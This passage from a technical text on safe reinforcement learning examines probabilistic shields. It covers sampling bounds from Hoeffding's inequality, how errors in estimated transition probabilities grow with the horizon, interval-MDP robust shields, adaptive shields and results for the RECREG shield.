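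The results are reward curves for the two values of q. They show that the method can run on a model with more than 100,000 states, but the paper gives no running times and does not compare SC2 with any other method, so it is hard to judge how much computation the extra expressiveness adds. The amount is likely to grow quickly with the formula. If the program stores 100 profiles per state and an action has four possible next states, there are 100⁴ = 100 million ways to combine the profiles for that action alone. The agent's output grows too. With five actions, four next states per action and two path formulas, it has to output 40 probabilities for the next profiles at every step, in addition to the five action probabilities.

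The experiments could have used a simpler comparison, because a strict enough avoidance bound also enforces their formula. A run that enters a state where the chance of staying safe is below 0.6 has more than a 0.4 chance of ending in an accident. If more than 10 percent of runs entered such a state, more than 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 percent of runs would end in an accident. A risk-budget shield with a bound of 0.04 therefore guarantees the formula for q = 0.9, and a bound of 0.2 is enough for q = 0.5.

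This substitute can be too strict. For the two gambles, by the same argument, the accident probability must be at most 5/12 × 5/12 ≈ 0.17. Both actions have a higher accident probability, so the risk-budget shield would find no permitted policy, whereas SC2 could allow the immediate gamble.

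## Sampling and errors in the transition probabilities

An exact check needs every transition probability of the model. If the model is too large for an exact check, a program can simulate runs and count how many are safe. If the probabilities are only estimates, the program can still check the estimated model exactly, but errors in the estimates carry over to the result.

### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

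Suppose a program has to find the probability μ that an agent with a fixed policy stays safe for n steps from its current state. It simulates m runs of n steps and uses the share of safe runs as its estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the average of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, limits the probability of a large error:

P(|estimate − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²)

The right side is at most δ if 2mε² ≥ ln(2/δ), which gives the number of runs:

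m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Goodall and Belardinelli use this bound to justify their look-ahead shield. Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. This δ is unrelated to the δ of the δ-shield.

For ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 5.2983 / 0.0002 ≈ 26,491.6, so 26,492 runs are enough. The number of states does not appear in the formula, because each run contributes only one yes-or-no result, however large the model is. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs. Reducing δ has a much smaller effect. Dividing it by 100, to 0.0001, raises the number of runs to 49,518, which is less than twice as many.

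Sampling estimates the probability for one state under one policy, whereas an exact check covers all states at once. On the million-state model with n = 20, an exact check of a policy evaluates 400 million transitions, while sampling from a single state takes only about 530,000 simulated steps. Estimating the probability from all million states, with 99 percent confidence that every estimate is within 0.01, would take 95,570 runs per state, or about 1.9 trillion steps in total. This is nearly 5,000 times the work of the exact check. Sampling therefore suits a shield that needs an answer only for the agent's current state.

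Simulation also requires a fixed policy, so it cannot directly give the lowest risk over all policies. For a nested formula, a program would need a new batch of simulations at every state where it evaluates the inner formula.

### Accepting a policy on the basis of an estimate

To verify P≥1−Δ(G≤n ¬unsafe), the program has to allow for error in the estimate, so it accepts the policy only if the estimate is at least 1 − Δ + ε. In their 2023 experiments with Atari games, Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09 and simulated 512 runs per decision, so the shield accepted an action only if at least 507 runs were safe. This is much stricter than the nominal limit of 0.1, since the shield would usually reject even a policy with a risk of 0.05, which would produce about 26 unsafe runs on average.

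Over ten million training steps, the shield reduced violations from 427,476 to 10,936 in the game Kung-Fu Master and from 73,641 to 40,147 in Seaquest, with a single training run per game. The simulations used a neural network that learned the game during training, so the remaining violations may come from errors in the network as well as from sampling errors or a poor backup policy.

Estimating small risks requires many runs. If Δ is 0.001, an estimate with an error of 0.01 is useless, and ε = 0.0005 with δ = 0.01 requires about 10.6 million runs. A program could instead accept a policy only if every run is safe. It would then need 4,603 runs to rule out a risk of 0.001 or more with 99 percent confidence, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01. However, it would reject a policy with an acceptable risk of 0.0005 about nine times out of ten.

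The confidence level applies to each check separately. With δ = 0.01, on average up to ten of every thousand checks could produce an estimate whose error is too large.

### How errors grow with the horizon

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of outcomes. Suppose an estimated model of the careful step has probabilities of 0.5 for staying on the ledge, 0.41 for reaching the goal and 0.09 for falling. The true values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.01.

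Let α be the largest such distance in any state when the agent follows a fixed policy. Suppose two simulations start in the same state, one using the true probabilities and the other using the estimates. While both are in the same state, a program can draw their next states jointly so that they differ with probability at most α. The probability that the simulations separate within n steps is therefore at most nα. One run can be safe and the other unsafe only if they separate, so the errors change the n-step probability by at most nα.

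For a careful robot on the ledge, the true two-step risk is 0.15 and the estimated risk is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.135. The difference of 0.015 is within the bound of 2 × 0.01. In other models, the error can nearly reach the bound. If a machine fails with probability 0.0005 per step but the model sets this probability to 0, the true risk over 20 steps is 1 − 0.9995²⁰ ≈ 0.00995, the estimated risk is 0, and the bound on the difference is 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01.

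A theorem by Goodall and Belardinelli combines this error with the sampling error. It allows ε/2 for each, so the program needs m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) runs, four times as many as before. For the transition probabilities, the theorem requires α ≤ ε/n, which is too weak by a factor of two. The proof limits the shift to nα/2, but even a single step can shift a probability by α. The theorem holds with α ≤ ε/(2n). Their 2024 paper uses a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and requires it to be at most ε²/(2n²), which implies α ≤ ε/(2n) by a standard inequality.

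For ε = δ = 0.01 and n = 20, the program needs 105,967 simulated runs and α can be at most 0.00025. Simulated runs are easy to generate, but estimating the probabilities this accurately takes a lot of real data. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one transition probability to within 0.00025 with 99 percent confidence takes about 42 million trials of the action. The 2023 paper's separate bound for all next states together gives about 2.1 billion trials per action in a grid with five actions and four possible next states.

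This many trials is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Goodall and Belardinelli note that accuracy may matter only in the states relevant to safety. Still, the bounds grow with the square of the horizon n, because doubling n halves the permitted α, which quadruples the number of trials.

### Without a horizon, a tiny error can change everything

Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.000001 at each step, but this probability is 0 in the model. The total variation distance is only 0.000001. The true probability of failure is about 0.001 over a thousand steps, about 0.63 over a million, and 1 if the machine runs forever, but in the model it is always 0. An error bound for unbounded probabilities that depends only on α therefore can't be lower than the trivial bound of 1.

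Data alone also cannot show that a machine never fails. A machine that fails with probability one in a million at each step has a 37 percent chance of running for a million steps without failing.

Knowing which transitions are possible would be enough in this case, since any possible failure eventually happens, but it is not enough in general. At each step, the pump from an earlier section breaks with probability 0.0000005 and reaches the end of its service life with the same probability, so its risk of eventually breaking is 0.5. If the two probabilities were 0.0000009 and 0.0000001 instead, the risk would be 0.9, even though the possible transitions are the same and the total variation distance between the two transition distributions is only 0.0000004.

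### Ranges of probabilities

A program can avoid relying on a single estimate by giving each transition a range of probabilities. The result is called an *interval MDP*. To compute the risk of an action, the program uses the most dangerous distribution within the ranges:

x(s) = minₐ max Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), summed over all s′

The minimum is over the agent's actions and the maximum is over all distributions P that the ranges allow. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, x(s) is at least the true lowest risk, even without a horizon.

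Suppose the ranges for the careful step extend 0.02 on either side of the true values. The most dangerous distribution gives a fall probability 0.12 and the goal probability 0.38, which leaves 0.5 for staying on the ledge. A careful robot's worst-case risk there is 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24 instead of 0.2. A shield with a threshold of 0.22 would block the shortcut, although the true risk is below the threshold.

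Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality to derive ranges for the transition probabilities. They divide the permitted failure probability equally among the transitions, so that all the ranges are correct at once with the chosen confidence. After N trials of an action, each range extends √(ln(2/δ′) / (2N)) on either side of the estimated probability, where δ′ is the failure probability assigned to each transition.

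The robot has eight transitions with uncertain probabilities: three for the detour, three for the careful step and two for the dash. For 90 percent confidence, δ′ is 0.1 / 8 = 0.0125, and a margin of 0.02 requires 6,344 trials of each action. The robot would fall about 1,900 times while learning about the dash alone. A shield built this way may therefore come too late, unless the data come from a simulator or earlier runs.

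### Shields for learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded runs and cannot try anything new before it is deployed. The shield of Galesloot and colleagues, published in May 2026, requires the designer to know the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. For each action, a program computes the worst-case probability of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states, if the agent makes the best choices afterwards. The shield removes actions for which this probability is too low.

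A shield can be combined with *safe policy improvement*, a family of methods for finding a policy that is, with high confidence, at most slightly worse than the one that produced the data. On its own, safe policy improvement ensures safety only to the extent that the original policy was safe.

The ranges contain the true probabilities with the chosen confidence. When they do, each allowed action leaves the agent a way to meet the safety threshold from then on. As in the three-stage example, this guarantee alone does not bound the risk of a whole run. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases. It also improved average and worst-case performance, particularly with little data.

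### Robust shields for a whole run

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) bounds the risk of the whole run by extending the risk-budget shield to sets of possible transition probabilities. It assumes the designer has data from earlier runs or a simulator, and that the sets built from this data contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. The shield checks the agent's budgets for the next states as before, but averages them under the worst distribution in the set.

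With margins of 0.02, the ledge needs a budget of at least 0.24, so a robot with a budget of 0.22 can't take the shortcut. Running 16 times as many trials would reduce the margins to 0.005. The worst-case risk would then be 0.105 / 0.5 = 0.21, and the shield would allow the shortcut.

The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for all probabilities in the sets. These policies are also safe in the real environment, with the same confidence that the sets contain the true probabilities. The shield blocks any policy that is safe in reality but not in the worst case until the sets become smaller.

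In the experiments, the shields kept the agents safe, and the agents' rewards rose as the number of samples increased. By contrast, a shield that used point estimates of the transition probabilities could violate the safety requirement.

### Adaptive shields

An agent may have to collect its own data while a shield is already supervising it. For their adaptive shield, published in August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues assume that the possible transitions are known and that every run starts in the initial state. By default, a program updates the ranges and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

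At first the ranges for the transition probabilities are so wide that a cautious shield would block almost every action. The agent collects no data about blocked actions, so even a safe one could stay blocked forever. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick a random action with probability 0.05 at each step, without the shield checking it.

This exception means that the shield can't guarantee safety during training. Only one of the tested methods, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gives a guarantee on the ranges from a finite amount of data. The default method has no such guarantee but needs less data to produce useful ranges. With enough visits to every transition, both methods converge to the true probabilities.

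In most of the five test environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as a shield that had the true probabilities from the beginning. Caution generally helped, except in a simulation where an aircraft had to avoid another plane. The agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. The probability ranges along this route became narrow, so it appeared safer than less explored alternatives, and the shield kept the agent on it.

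The horizon also had a large effect. In one environment, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. The final policy had an accident in 40.1 percent of episodes when the horizon was 75 steps or fewer, and in none when it was 100 steps or more.

### RECREG with estimated probabilities

RECREG, the shield by Goodall and Belardinelli that sets a separate risk limit for each step, can also estimate the transition probabilities from the agent's experience. It then allows an action only if the estimated risk is at least ε′ below the limit. If the shield checks the estimated model exactly, this margin compensates for errors of up to ε′/H per step, where H is the horizon of the check. If it samples runs instead, the errors can be at most half as large, for the same reason as in the 2023 theorem.

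The guarantee requires enough trials of every action in every state, so it does not cover early training. It also assumes that any action whose eventual risk reaches the limit does so within H steps. With a limit of 0.01, H would have to be at least 10,051 for the machine that fails with probability 0.000001 per step. In the experiments, H was 5 for media streaming and 4 for bridge crossing.

The table compares this mode with the exact mode.

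| Environment | Required safety | Exact: reward | Exact: safety | Estimated: reward | Estimated: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −22.9 | 0.985 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Larger colour bomb grid | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 23.2 | 0.996 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.063 | 0.984 |

In the first three environments, the agent lost little reward by estimating the probabilities, and it met the safety requirement. In Pac-Man, it received almost no reward and still fell slightly short of the required safety. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such failures in larger environments to difficulties with estimation and exploration.

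The estimated mode is also slower because it repeats the check as the agent acts. In Pac-Man, the exact mode processed about 2,600 steps per second. The estimated mode processed about 250 when it checked the estimated model exactly, and about 27 when it sampled 10,000 runs per check. Sampling was slower in all four environments with reported speeds because these models are small enough to check exactly.

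Even 10,000 runs leave an error of up to 0.016 at 99 percent confidence. If RECREG divided the total risk of 0.04 in media streaming equally among the 40 steps, each step would have a limit of 0.001. Each check would then need more than 2.6 million runs to bring the error below that limit.
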